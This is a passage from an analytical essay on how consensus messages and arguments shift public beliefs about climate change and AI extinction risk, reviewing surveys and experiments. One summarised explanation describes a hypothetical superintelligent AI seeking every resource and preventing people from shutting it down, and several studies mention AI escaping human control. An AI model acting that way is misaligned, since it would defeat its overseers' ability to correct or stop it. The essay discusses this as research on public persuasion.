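These effects may be on the low side, because the participants came largely through social media and 68% had a university degree, so many were probably already convinced about climate change. But the numbers are in line with earlier work. Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised perceived agreement by 0.55 and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12, on a measure almost identical to *d*. The effects for climate change and genetically modified food were very similar, so the pattern isn't limited to climate change.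 There were too few experiments on vaccines to draw a conclusion about them.

### Does perceived agreement change what people believe?

Researchers agree that consensus messages change what people think scientists believe. They disagree about whether that change causes people to change their own beliefs. This matters here because the disagreement is about whether people defer to experts.

The debate about the gateway model became heated over a 2015 experiment that van der Linden and three colleagues published in support of it. Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalysed the data and argued that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. In Kahan's view, a badly specified statistical model had hidden this. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017), in *Gateway illusion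 or cultural cognition confusion?*, replied that the message had directly influenced key beliefs and had influenced policy support indirectly, as the gateway model predicts. They supported their reply with a large replication. In a later summary, Landrum and Slater call the question hotly debated and note that some other researchers have failed to replicate the effects.

Much of the trouble comes from how researchers calculate an indirect effect. They multiply two numbers:

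indirect effect = a × b

Here a is how much the message raises perceived agreement, and b is how much belief rises with perceived agreement. Researchers assign the message at random, so a is a causal effect, but b may be only a correlation because they don't randomly assign perceived agreement. People who trust scientists, for example, may both assume that scientists agree and accept what they say. In that case b would be positive even if learning about the agreement changed nobody's mind, and a × b could look like a significant indirect effect even though the message had no effect on belief.

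*Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (Czarnek and Kossowska, 2024) shows that correlational and causal evidence can differ widely. In a survey of 699 Poles in December 2021, people who thought more medical scientists considered COVID-19 vaccines safe were much more likely to believe that the vaccines worked. The correlation was 0.69, very high for survey answers. But trust in scientists correlated about as strongly with both perceived agreement and belief. The published correlations imply that, among people with equal trust, the correlation between perceived agreement and belief falls to about 0.38. Other shared causes might reduce it further.

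Czarnek and Kossowska then ran two experiments in which some people read that medical scientists agree the vaccines are safe. The message increased perceived agreement, and the increase lasted in the experiment that followed people for a week, which suggests that participants weren't only repeating a number they had just seen. But their attitudes to the vaccines and their intentions to get vaccinated didn't change significantly. Adding an acknowledgement that the public was divided made no difference, and the message worked no better on people who trusted scientists.

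The result is only limited evidence against the gateway model. The two experiments together had about 1,660 participants. Detecting an effect of 0.12, the average in the meta-analysis, with 80% power requires nearly 1,100 people per group, or about 2,200 for a single comparison, unless researchers adjust for earlier answers. So Czarnek and Kossowska might well have missed an effect of the usual size. They also cite earlier work in which news of medical agreement about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine did reduce worry and increase support for vaccination. Their experiments do rule out an effect close to what the correlation of 0.69 would suggest.

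*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) provides newer evidence for the model. It combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and found that the whole chain fitted the data, with significant effects on belief, worry and policy support. Pooling makes the estimates more precise, but if trust inflates b in each study, it will also inflate b in the combined analysis. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change and GM food safety* describes an experiment in which some people read that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others read that only 63% did. Varying the figure in both directions is a good way to test whether belief follows it, but the study also relied on a mediation analysis to link the steps.

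A more cautious estimate of b divides one experimental effect by another. In the 27-country test, the message raised perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations and belief in human causation by 0.10. If the message worked only by raising perceived agreement, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived agreement raised belief by about 0.2 standard deviations. This is evidence that people defer to scientists, but much less than the correlations suggest. The estimate would be too low if part of the 0.47 was people repeating the number in the message, and too high if the message persuaded people in some other way, such as by changing how they saw the scientists.

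### When the experts are AI researchers

At least one study has tested consensus messages about AI, but it is about benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, which appeared online in February 2026, reports two preregistered experiments based on the gateway model. Consensus messages raised perceived agreement, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope. These in turn increased people's support for AI research and their willingness to raise awareness of it. Beliefs mattered more among people who doubted that scientists could work together effectively, while hope mattered more among those who were confident that they could.

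The study makes it more plausible that people take notice of agreement among AI scientists. But the effects on support are indirect, so the doubts about b apply here too. Hope is also different from fear, and a message that makes people hopeful about AI research might even work against a warning. These experiments don't show how large an effect a consensus of worried scientists would have.

The climate results are hard to apply to AI mainly because there is no comparable consensus to report. Reviews of the climate literature find at least 97% agreement on a factual claim, that human activity is changing the climate. The extinction statement has no such percentage, because its list of signatories shows how many experts signed but not how many were asked or would have refused. According to Columbia Journalism Review, even the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat looked like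 or how to stop it.

An expert warning is probably less effective without a number. Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement on Human-Caused Climate Change*, found that Americans gave higher estimates of scientific agreement after reading a numeric statement than after a non-numeric one. But the numbers that could honestly be used for AI are much less impressive than the 97% used for climate change. The obvious one comes from the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Reporting this as "half of AI researchers agree" would misdescribe the answers, because the researchers gave a range of probabilities rather than voting for or against a claim.

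Some experts also reject the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, explains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part because many of the questions assumed the perspective of people worried about existential risk. Journalists could also find support for the opposite headline. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers suggests they are not concerned about this threat.

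A climate experiment gives some idea of what happens when people see both kinds of headline. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, a consensus message alone raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by 19.7 percentage points, and a misleading counter-message alone lowered it by 9.0 points. When people saw the consensus message and then the counter-message, their estimate rose by only 0.5 points. Preparing people for the misinformation preserved up to two-thirds of the consensus message's effect. Someone warning about AI could not honestly use that remedy, because AI researchers really do disagree.

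In other respects AI may be an easier case than climate change. In the 27-country test, the messages did more to correct people's estimates of expert agreement if they were new to them, and in 2023 many people had not heard that AI scientists feared extinction. Opinions on AI were also less partisan. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that political ideology and media habits predict people's views of climate science much better than their views of AI science. Both advantages have probably shrunk since the warnings of September 2026, because the warnings received so much coverage and liberals and conservatives have moved so far apart on the question.

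Climate messages also benefit from giving a figure higher than most people expect. Someone who guessed 85% has a reason to become more convinced when she reads 97%. With AI, the figure may be lower than people expect. The median researcher's 5% is a third of the median American's estimate in June 2023, so hearing it gives many people a reason to worry less. In the AI Impacts poll, people who read about expert opinion lowered their estimates.

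## Why did news of expert opinion lower people's estimates in one survey?

In 2024 Katja Grace, who also led the large survey of AI researchers, and Nathan Young wrote a list of arguments that AI threatens humanity. They then ran what AI Impacts describes as a "casual little survey" to see whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. They didn't design it to compare experts with arguments. The results confused them, and they ended up running four rounds with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main one. Of the eleven texts they tested, the one about expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. This surprised Grace, because people constantly cite expert opinion in public to justify concern about extinction.

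The most likely explanation is that the text cited a figure of 5%, which was lower than most respondents' existing estimates. But the survey was so small that the text may have ranked last partly by chance.

### The eleven texts

AI Impacts recruited its respondents through Positly, a website that finds people for online studies. It first asked them how likely very advanced AI, if developed, would be to cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Each person then read one text, reported whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

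In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. Excluding people who read the placebo argument about music, the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. In the first round, when AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about human affairs getting out of control. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* describes each briefly. One is that AI may give some people far more power to create the future they want, and that people who get along well enough today might then choose futures that others would find catastrophic. For example, a utilitarian might fill the world with machines that produce pleasure, while a deep ecologist might return it to nature. Another is that AI will speed up the invention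 of other dangerous technologies and make them available to more people. A third is that events may move too fast for people to make meaningful decisions about them.

Arguments about AI systems as hostile or superior agents came next. One of these, about capable systems with the wrong goals, was the closest to the usual case for extinction risk. This order fits the 2026 Quinnipiac poll, in which more Americans were concerned about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own.

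The arguments that Grace and Young had thought weakest ranked near the bottom. These included the arguments that developers don't understand the inner workings of their systems, that AI will intensify competition, and that AI will have large effects, which tend to bring large risks. The music text ranked third from last.

Yet people rated the music text as the third most compelling of the eleven. The differences were small, since every text averaged between 2 and 3, but it is odd that a text with no bearing on human extinction was rated higher than most of the real arguments. Grace took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. But the text claimed that AI might contribute a lot to music production, which is quite believable, and people may have rated how well it supported that claim. If so, the changes in people's estimates are better evidence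 than the ratings, and by that measure the placebo was about as unpersuasive as it should have been.

Some individual answers make little sense on either measure. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

The placebo also makes the result for expert opinion harder to explain. If people didn't care what experts think, the expert text should have had about the same effect as the text about music. But it did worse, so unless that was chance, something in the expert text pushed estimates down.

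### A number below most people's own

The expert text on AI Impacts' list has two premises. The first is that AI researchers, forecasting experts, AI risk specialists, relevant social scientists and some others are the people best placed to judge the risk. The second is that the median members of these groups often put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction or similar disempowerment.

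It isn't certain which wording respondents read. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, an August 2024 snapshot of the same list, has "0.4% to 5%" where the later version has "5%". The report on the survey links to the list but doesn't reprint the expert text. A reader's comment quotes the version with 5% alone. Neither version gives a figure above 5%.

Before reading anything, the respondents gave estimates that averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. So most of them learned from the text that experts were less pessimistic than they were. The same reader guessed, in a comment on the AI Impacts blog, that people had moved their answers toward the experts' number.

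A simple model shows what that would do. Suppose each person takes a weighted average of their own estimate and the experts':

p′ = (1 − w)p + w·e

Here p is the person's first estimate, e is the experts' figure and p′ is the new estimate. The weight w runs from 0, for someone who ignores the experts, to 1, for someone who adopts their figure. If w is 0.2 and the experts' figure is 5%, a person who started at 24% drops to 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 5 = 20.2%, while a person who started at 1% rises to 1.8%.

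The table gives the new estimates for people at three starting points, all with the same weight of 0.2:

| First estimate | Experts say 5% | Experts say 10% | Experts say 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| 11% | 9.8% | 10.8% | 18.8% |
| 24% | 20.2% | 21.2% | 29.2% |

Everyone in the table defers to experts to the same degree. Their estimates rise or fall depending only on whether the experts' number is above or below their own. A fall in the average estimate is therefore not evidence that people distrust experts. People who ignored the experts wouldn't have changed their estimates, and under this model those who trust experts most would have lowered theirs the most.

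Even alarming news can lower a reader's estimate if it contains a number below the reader's own guess. Under the model, a reader who had guessed 24% and took Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" as 10% would become slightly less pessimistic.

The model also implies that a group's average can fall even when at least half its members raise their estimates. The average changes by w × (e − the group's average), which for the expert text is 0.2 × (5 − 24), a fall of 3.8 points. It falls whenever the experts' number is below 24%, but half the respondents started at 11% or less, so any number above 11% would raise the estimates of at least half of them. If AI Impacts had quoted the AI researchers' mean of 16.2% instead of their median of 5%, at least half of its respondents should have raised their estimates while the average still fell by about 1.6 points. Whether experts "increased concern" would then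 have depended on whether Grace and Young reported the change in the average or the share of respondents who raised their estimates.

### Deference or anchoring?

The same equation would also describe anchoring in people who don't trust experts at all. In deference, w reflects how much someone trusts the source, whereas in anchoring it reflects how strongly any number influences a person who has no firm estimate of their own. Researchers can't distinguish the two from a single poll with a single expert figure.

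The survey does show a hint of anchoring, though. Respondents who gave their probabilities by choosing from buttons labeled with ranges gave substantially lower first estimates than people who used other formats. Young suggested that the buttons for "<1%" and "1-5%" had made low answers more noticeable or more socially acceptable, and Grace agreed. No expert had endorsed the numbers on those buttons. If the labels alone can lower people's estimates of the chance of human extinction, a 5% figure in a paragraph can too, whoever it comes from.

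The reader who proposed the explanation also doubted that the first estimates were sincere, arguing that the world would look quite different if the median American really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. Perhaps people pick a number like 11% or 24% to express "this is a serious possibility", then lower it when they see that experts use 5% to express the same thing. Their stated probability would then fall without any change in how they view the danger.

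A lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean less concern, and AI Impacts didn't ask how worried people were or whether they wanted governments to act. A person could go from 24% to 20% and become more worried, having learned that experts share their vague fear. Another commenter on the AI Impacts blog pointed out that the expert text was meant to show only that a catastrophe is possible, not that it is likely. Someone who already puts the risk at 24% accepts that it is possible, so they would learn from the text only that the experts' estimate is lower.

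### How much of the ranking is luck?

Only about 45 people read each text. In a group that behaved like the whole sample, nine people would have raised their estimates, seven would have lowered them and 29 would have left them unchanged. The answers of two or three people could determine whether such a group showed a rise or a fall. A single drop like the one from 26% to 0% would lower the average of a group of 45 by about 0.6 points, almost half of the average rise across all the real arguments.

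The evidence for even that overall rise is weak. Of the 500 people, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, or roughly 100 people against 75. If each of those 175 people had been equally likely to move in either direction, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time.

The expert text may also have come last by luck. If all eleven texts had exactly the same effect, it would still finish at the bottom one time in eleven. The best evidence that the ranking isn't all noise is that the arguments Grace and Young thought weakest did end up near the bottom, along with the placebo. That is mild support for the ranking as a whole, but little support for the position of any single text.

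The answer formats add to the uncertainty. People who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice, so some of their changes may not reflect a change of opinion. Buttons could hide some changes and exaggerate others. One button covered 5% to 25%, so someone whose estimate fell from 24% to 20.2% would press it both times and seem not to have moved. Someone who went from 4.9% to 5.1% would press a different button the second time. AI Impacts treated each range as roughly its geometric mean, about 2.2% for the lower button and 11.2% for the higher one, so this change would count as a rise of nine points.

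AI Impacts calls the survey "small and scrappy" and warns that it did no careful analysis or error checking. It also mentions no analysis plan registered in advance. The explanation about the 5% came from a reader who had already seen the result, so it could still be right but needs a new test.

Some of that testing wouldn't require a new survey, because AI Impacts has published the individual answers. The averaging model can be rewritten as p′ − p = w(e − p). If the model is right, people who read the expert text should have lowered their estimates if they started above 5% and raised them if they started below 5%. Those who started at 80% should have lowered their estimates much more than those who started at 10%.

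This pattern alone wouldn't prove much, since people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the second time, whatever they read in between. If the experts' number had an effect, people who read the expert text should have moved toward 5% more than people who read the music text. With 45 people in each group, this comparison would give a rough answer, but a better one than a ranking would.

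### What a repeat could settle

The survey compared nine arguments for worrying with a version of expert opinion that most respondents could reasonably have found reassuring, so it doesn't show that Americans care more about reasons than about authority. The arguments may also have included expert cues. For most of them, AI Impacts' list names people who probably endorse the argument, such as Yoshua Bengio for the one about dangerous technologies. If respondents saw those names, they saw famous scientists linked to some of the arguments but none named in the text about expert opinion.

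A repeat of the survey should first test the expert text without its number, telling people only that many experts consider the risk substantial. That wording would be much closer to the 2023 extinction statement, which gives no probability. If it raised estimates while the version with 5% lowered them, the number would explain the drop. If both versions lowered estimates compared with the music text, people would have to be reacting against the experts themselves, perhaps because they don't trust them or because "substantial" sounded milder than they had expected.

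Another group could read the placebo text with an irrelevant 5% figure added, such as the share of new songs that use AI. If their estimates fell as much as those of people who read the experts' 5%, the original result would look like anchoring. If only the experts' 5% lowered estimates, the result would look like deference to the experts.

Researchers could also vary the expert estimate they show people, using only real figures. The survey of AI researchers provides three: the medians of 5% and 10%, from different versions of the question, and the mean of 16.2%. If people average, their estimates should rise steadily as the figure they see rises, and researchers could estimate w from the size of the rise. They would have to tell people which question and statistic each figure came from, and explain the other two afterwards.

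The effect of a named expert is harder to isolate. A survey could tell some people that Geoffrey Hinton fears extinction, without giving a figure, and tell others the same about an unnamed researcher. Any difference in their answers could reflect Hinton's fame and whatever else people have read about him, as well as his expertise. Including his estimate would bring back the problem of showing people a number.

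Detecting a three-point difference between two of these texts would take about 400 people per text, nearly ten times as many as AI Impacts had, under the assumptions used earlier for people who answer both before and after reading. The repeat should also measure how worried people are and what they want governments to do. If the experts' 5% lowered people's estimates without changing their worry or their support for safety rules, it would have changed only the number they use to describe the danger.

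## What does reading the reasons do?

The short texts in the AI Impacts poll did little to raise people's estimates, but a fuller explanation might do more. Results from studies of longer texts, videos and talks range from no clear effect to almost four in five readers becoming more concerned. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers measured change, and the largest figure comes from the study with the weakest design.

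### Adding an explanation to a claim

Clearer Thinking's experiment with 16 concerns about AI is the most careful of these studies. Travis M. reports that in October 2025, 200 Americans read only definitions of the concerns, while another 203 also read explanations of them. Everyone rated how concerned they were about each one, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

The explanation of superintelligence is a little over 300 words long and names no experts. Readers first imagine an AI that is better than the greatest human mathematician, psychologist and investor, then a billion copies of it working together, each doing 1,000 hours of research for every minute a person does. They then read that anyone who controlled such a system might control the world, but that perhaps nobody could control it. An AI with the goal of making as much money as possible might need every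 resource on the planet. It would also have a reason to prevent people from stopping it, since it would make less money if they did.

This is a compressed version of the usual case for extinction risk, and it is weakest on where the AI's goals come from. In it, an inventor gives the AI a bad goal, so a reader can reply that inventors should choose a better one. It leaves out the harder problem, which is that training may produce goals nobody chose.

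Even the people who saw only the definition read that a superintelligent AI might gain the power to shape civilization "in ways harmful to humanity". The groups therefore differed in whether they read reasons for the claim, which makes the experiment an unusually direct test of what those reasons add.

Averaged over all 16 concerns, the explanations raised concern by 0.14 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This estimate is too uncertain to support Travis M.'s conclusion that the extra information made no difference. A quarter of the participants had an average rating below 2 and the median was 2.63, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 if the ratings roughly follow a bell curve. With 200 people per group, the true effect could then plausibly lie anywhere between −0.04 and 0.32. The upper end is larger than the rise of 0.25 to 0.28 that Hoes and Gilardi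 found from catastrophe headlines, on a scale of the same width.

The estimated effect of the explanations is about 0.15 standard deviations, three times the effect of the 97% message on worry about climate change. So the explanations may well have had an effect of normal size for this field, but the study was too small to confirm it.

The average also covers 15 concerns that have little or nothing to do with extinction. Some of the explanations weren't written to alarm. The one on bias mentions that human biases may be harder to detect and fix than those of AI, and the one on AI suffering begins by saying that AIs are not conscious as far as we know. If such texts lowered concern while the superintelligence text raised it, the changes would offset each other in the average. Ratings of a single concern also vary more between people than averages across all 16 do. If the standard deviation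 of the superintelligence ratings was about 1.3, the experiment could reliably detect an effect on that concern only if it was 0.36 or more.

Travis M. offers several explanations for the small effect. One, that people were already too worried to become much more so, seems unlikely because the median was 2.63 out of 4 and superintelligence ranked only 13th of the 16 concerns. Another, that people already had stable views, seems more likely because 74% of participants reported at least moderate knowledge of AI. A third is that concern depends on values as much as facts. This has little support, mainly the finding that traits such as spirituality had effects about as small as reading the explanations did.

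### Frightening and hopeful versions

Articles seem to have a larger effect when researchers compare them with no article. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Roniger wrote three articles about AI risk and randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups, three of which read an article. In all three articles, Roniger wrote that AI was advancing rapidly and might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. One article described only the risks, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

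The fearful article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 2% of the control group called the risk "extremely high", compared with 9% of people who read the fearful article. If the groups were equal in size, those shares represent about six people and 27 people. The fearful article also cut the share who called the risk "extremely low" to a third of the control group's. The articles ranked in the same order when Roniger asked how likely an existential catastrophe was within five or ten years.

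The three articles differed in their reasons as well as their tone. All three gave the same two routes to catastrophe, but the hopeful one also reported promising safety work, which is evidence that the danger is smaller. A reader who weighed every sentence carefully and felt nothing would still end up less concerned after reading it, so the comparison doesn't show that only tone matters.

Roniger's own analysis suggests that the fearful article worked mainly by frightening people, and that it would have had a larger effect if they hadn't found it less credible. This is weaker evidence than the differences between the groups, because Roniger randomised the articles but not the fear. People who already thought AI dangerous may have been more easily frightened by reading about it, or people may have become afraid because the argument convinced them.

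Which article worked best depended on what Roniger measured. All three increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the hopeful one increased it most, although the differences among the three weren't significant. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Roniger warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and because each tone had only one article, differences in writing quality could explain some of the results. The comparison with the control group is more reliable. It shows that an article containing both the warning and some reasons can raise concern, but not how much of the increase came from the reasons.

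### An hour with an author

The Harvard event in March 2026 gave people far more time with the argument. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections collected from colleagues. One objection was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals and values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

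Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose 20 points, but this was only one step among the seven ranges people could choose from, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one and 54 didn't change.

The rise was largest among people who had heard least about the subject:

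| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Chose a higher range | Chose a lower range | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing before. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with everyone else.

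One would expect this result if reasons persuade people, but also if newcomers are deferring to Soares. Newcomers can learn from an argument that people familiar with it have already taken into account. They also have less knowledge of their own to weigh against the speaker's, so deference should move them more too. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI, and Harvard's Division of Science co-hosted the event, which gave newcomers a strong cue that he was an expert. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The paper treats greater confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs, but trusting a confident speaker could have the same effect.

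The four-point decline among experts means very little. Two of the ten moved down, and a drop of one 20-point range each would account for the whole change. Attendees also reported their own categories, and did so only after the event. Someone who had just heard a surprising argument might decide they had known less than they thought, and that alone would make newcomers look easier to persuade.

Besides lacking a comparison group, the study had a very unusual audience. Even before the talk, 93% agreed with the wording of the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% in a national poll of voters in July 2023, so there were few people left to persuade on that question (96% agreed afterwards). About 180 people attended, but only half are in the main analysis. Forty filled in the first survey but not the second, and some may have left because they weren't impressed. Soares is also one of the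 paper's two authors. That doesn't make the answers wrong, but someone with no stake in the argument should repeat the study, preferably with a similar audience at a talk about another branch of science for comparison.

### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more public awareness of threats to humanity, measured the effect of real media coverage. In December 2022, its researcher Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, then read an article or watched a video and answered again. The mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to the Observatory's *Paper Summary*.

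Some of these items are mostly arguments, such as Vox's piece, which was presented as a 500-word explanation of the case that AI threatens humanity. Others are close to pure expert cues, such as a CNN video headed with physicist Stephen Hawking's warning and another billed as entrepreneur Elon Musk's "last warning". Videos raised awareness more than articles did. Georgiadis treats this as a difference between formats, but it could equally be a difference between famous people and unfamiliar writers.

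Georgiadis also asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. After reading the article or watching the video, an average of 40% either added AI to their list or moved it up. That is not a high figure, given that everyone had just been warned about this danger.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* also describes a second round, held in April 2023 with 350 Americans, that included two articles from Time magazine. One, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raised readers' mean estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, the most of any item. The other, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by about four points. Yet both articles raised concern by the same 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Each article had 50 readers, so the difference in estimates could be partly luck.

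Neither round had a comparison group, and the evidence that length matters is also weak. Longer articles and videos tended to raise awareness more, but they came from different authors and outlets, and the Observatory notes exceptions.

### Asking readers whether they have changed

The biggest effect comes from Wilson's pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, in which 79% of people said they had become more concerned. Each of the 100 participants read one of four texts. The answer options included three degrees of "more concerned" but only one option for "less". Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, who presumably knew which answer would please Wilson.

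The study is still valuable because it includes a text about experts alongside three arguments. The expert text described the open letter calling for a pause, named some of its signatories, and reported a survey in which most AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or another catastrophe. It also included the claim that humans could lose control through a series of worsening harms, so it doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of expert warnings. The arguments were an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally, an analogy with an eight-year-old who must hire somebody to run a trillion-dollar company, and a story in which people gradually hand over control.

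Wilson scored the answers from −1 for "less concerned" to 3 for "much more concerned":

| Text | Average score | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' views | 1.52 | 1 min 37 s |
| Literal goals | 1.24 | 3 min 5 s |
| Eight-year-old employer | 1.36 | 3 min 11 s |
| Gradual loss of control | 1.88 | 4 min 11 s |

The three arguments average 1.49, almost the same as the expert text. But only 25 people read each text, so the true difference between the expert text and the arguments could be about half a point in either direction. Wilson found no significant difference among the four texts. The story scored higher than the explanation of literal goals, the most abstract of the three arguments. That may also be chance, though it would make sense if people need to picture how humans could lose control of AI before they worry about it.

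In the AI Impacts poll, people who read that experts put the risk at around 5% tended to lower their own estimates. The expert text contained the same figure, but none of Wilson's 25 readers said it had made them less concerned. Both results would make sense if the figure lowers estimates while the experts' worry raises concern. But Wilson's readers could also have been responding to the famous names, or to a question whose wording encouraged them to say "more".

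### Preferring other messages

A message can also raise concern without being the most likely to make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three were about existential risk, and the rest about jobs, children, inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind, chose the most and least compelling in each set.

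Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Clearer Thinking's participants had similar priorities, rating job loss as their fourth-largest concern and superintelligence as their 13th.

But the method only compares messages with one another. Participants had to choose one as least compelling even if all four made them more willing to act, and nobody was asked to compare a message with no message at all. So the result doesn't show that warnings about extinction have no effect. It also doesn't show that the reasons failed, because messages this short had little room for any.

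Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people shut out reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI. The idea that people shut out reminders of death fits poorly with Roniger's experiment, in which the most frightening article raised people's ratings of the risk the most. People did find that article less credible, which could be a mild form of shutting it out, but they didn't dismiss the danger. A simpler explanation is that people do worry about extinction when they read about it but still care more about their jobs and children.

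### Why the results range from nothing to large

Some of the disagreement disappears once the method of recording change is clear. Three of the studies report how many people moved in each direction:

| Study | More concerned or higher estimate | Less concerned or lower estimate | No change | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 20% | 15% | 65% | Estimates before and after |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 33% | 7% | 61% | Ranges chosen before and after |
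| Wilson | 79% | 2% | 19% | People judged their own change |

It's hard to believe that Wilson's three-minute texts persuaded more than twice as many people as an hour with Soares did. More likely, as Graham and Coppock's findings suggest, many of Wilson's readers reported how worried they were rather than how much their worry had changed. People who had to give two estimates mostly gave the same one twice. Some of Wilson's readers may have become more worried without raising their estimates, but this probably doesn't explain the gap between 20% and 79%.

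The studies also measure the effect of different things. An article tells readers that AI might cause extinction and then explains why, so:

effect of the article = effect of the claim + effect of the explanation once people know the claim

Roniger and the Existential Risk Observatory measured the combined effect of the claim and its explanation, whereas Clearer Thinking measured only what the explanation added. The combined effect can be substantial even if the explanation adds almost nothing. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, which contained the claim and little else, give a very rough idea of the claim's own effect. Their effect was about twice as large as the 0.14 points from Clearer Thinking's explanations. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the bare claim accounts for about two-thirds of the combined effect. But one figure is about what AI is capable of and the other is about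 concern, and the uncertainty around 0.14 is wide enough that the explanation could have mattered as much as the claim.

The date of a study also affects the first term. In December 2022, only about 7% of the Observatory's participants listed AI among three possible causes of extinction before they saw the articles and videos. Most hadn't had this danger in mind, so simply introducing the idea could have raised their estimates, with or without good reasons. That is less likely to have happened in October 2025. The newness of the idea may partly explain why news items raised estimates by 6.8 points in 2022 while AI Impacts' short arguments raised them by about 1.3 in 2024, although the famous names and familiar news outlets could also have helped.

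The Harvard volunteers spent an hour with the argument, longer than people spent on the Observatory's articles and videos, but their mean estimate rose no more, by about six points. The audiences were too different for this to be a fair test of time spent, because volunteers who already put the risk at 50% and knew the argument had less reason to move than people who started at 13.5%. The Harvard newcomers are the better comparison, and their estimates rose by 12 points, but there were only 15 of them. None of these studies shows how long a rise lasts, though the Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

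The Harvard results and the small effect in Clearer Thinking's experiment are compatible if reasons mainly persuade people who haven't heard them before. Clearer Thinking could check this with data it already has, because it asked people how much they knew about AI before they read anything. About a quarter reported less than moderate knowledge. If novelty matters, the explanations should have raised their concern by more than 0.14 points. But each group had only about 50 such people, so the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of around half a point or more. Knowing little about AI also isn't quite the same as never having heard why it might be dangerous.

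## Does it matter whose name is on the warning?

The newcomers at the Harvard event may have changed their estimates because of Soares's reasons or because those reasons came from an expert. Researchers can separate the two by showing everyone the same text and changing only the *source label*, the name or role attached to it. In two recent experiments of this kind, one about AI and the environment and one with AI-written arguments about policy, the label made almost no difference. But both experiments attached the label to a full argument, and a name probably matters much more when a warning comes without an argument.

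### The same text under different labels

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, report an experiment with 2,142 Americans. A control group read nothing. Four other groups read a short text with either good news (AI saves energy and speeds up the move away from fossil fuels) or bad news (AI uses as much energy as whole nations). The messenger was either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5, and the texts changed the average as follows:

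| | Scientist | Journalist |
|---|---|---|
| **Good news** | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| **Bad news** | −28.4 | −30.4 |

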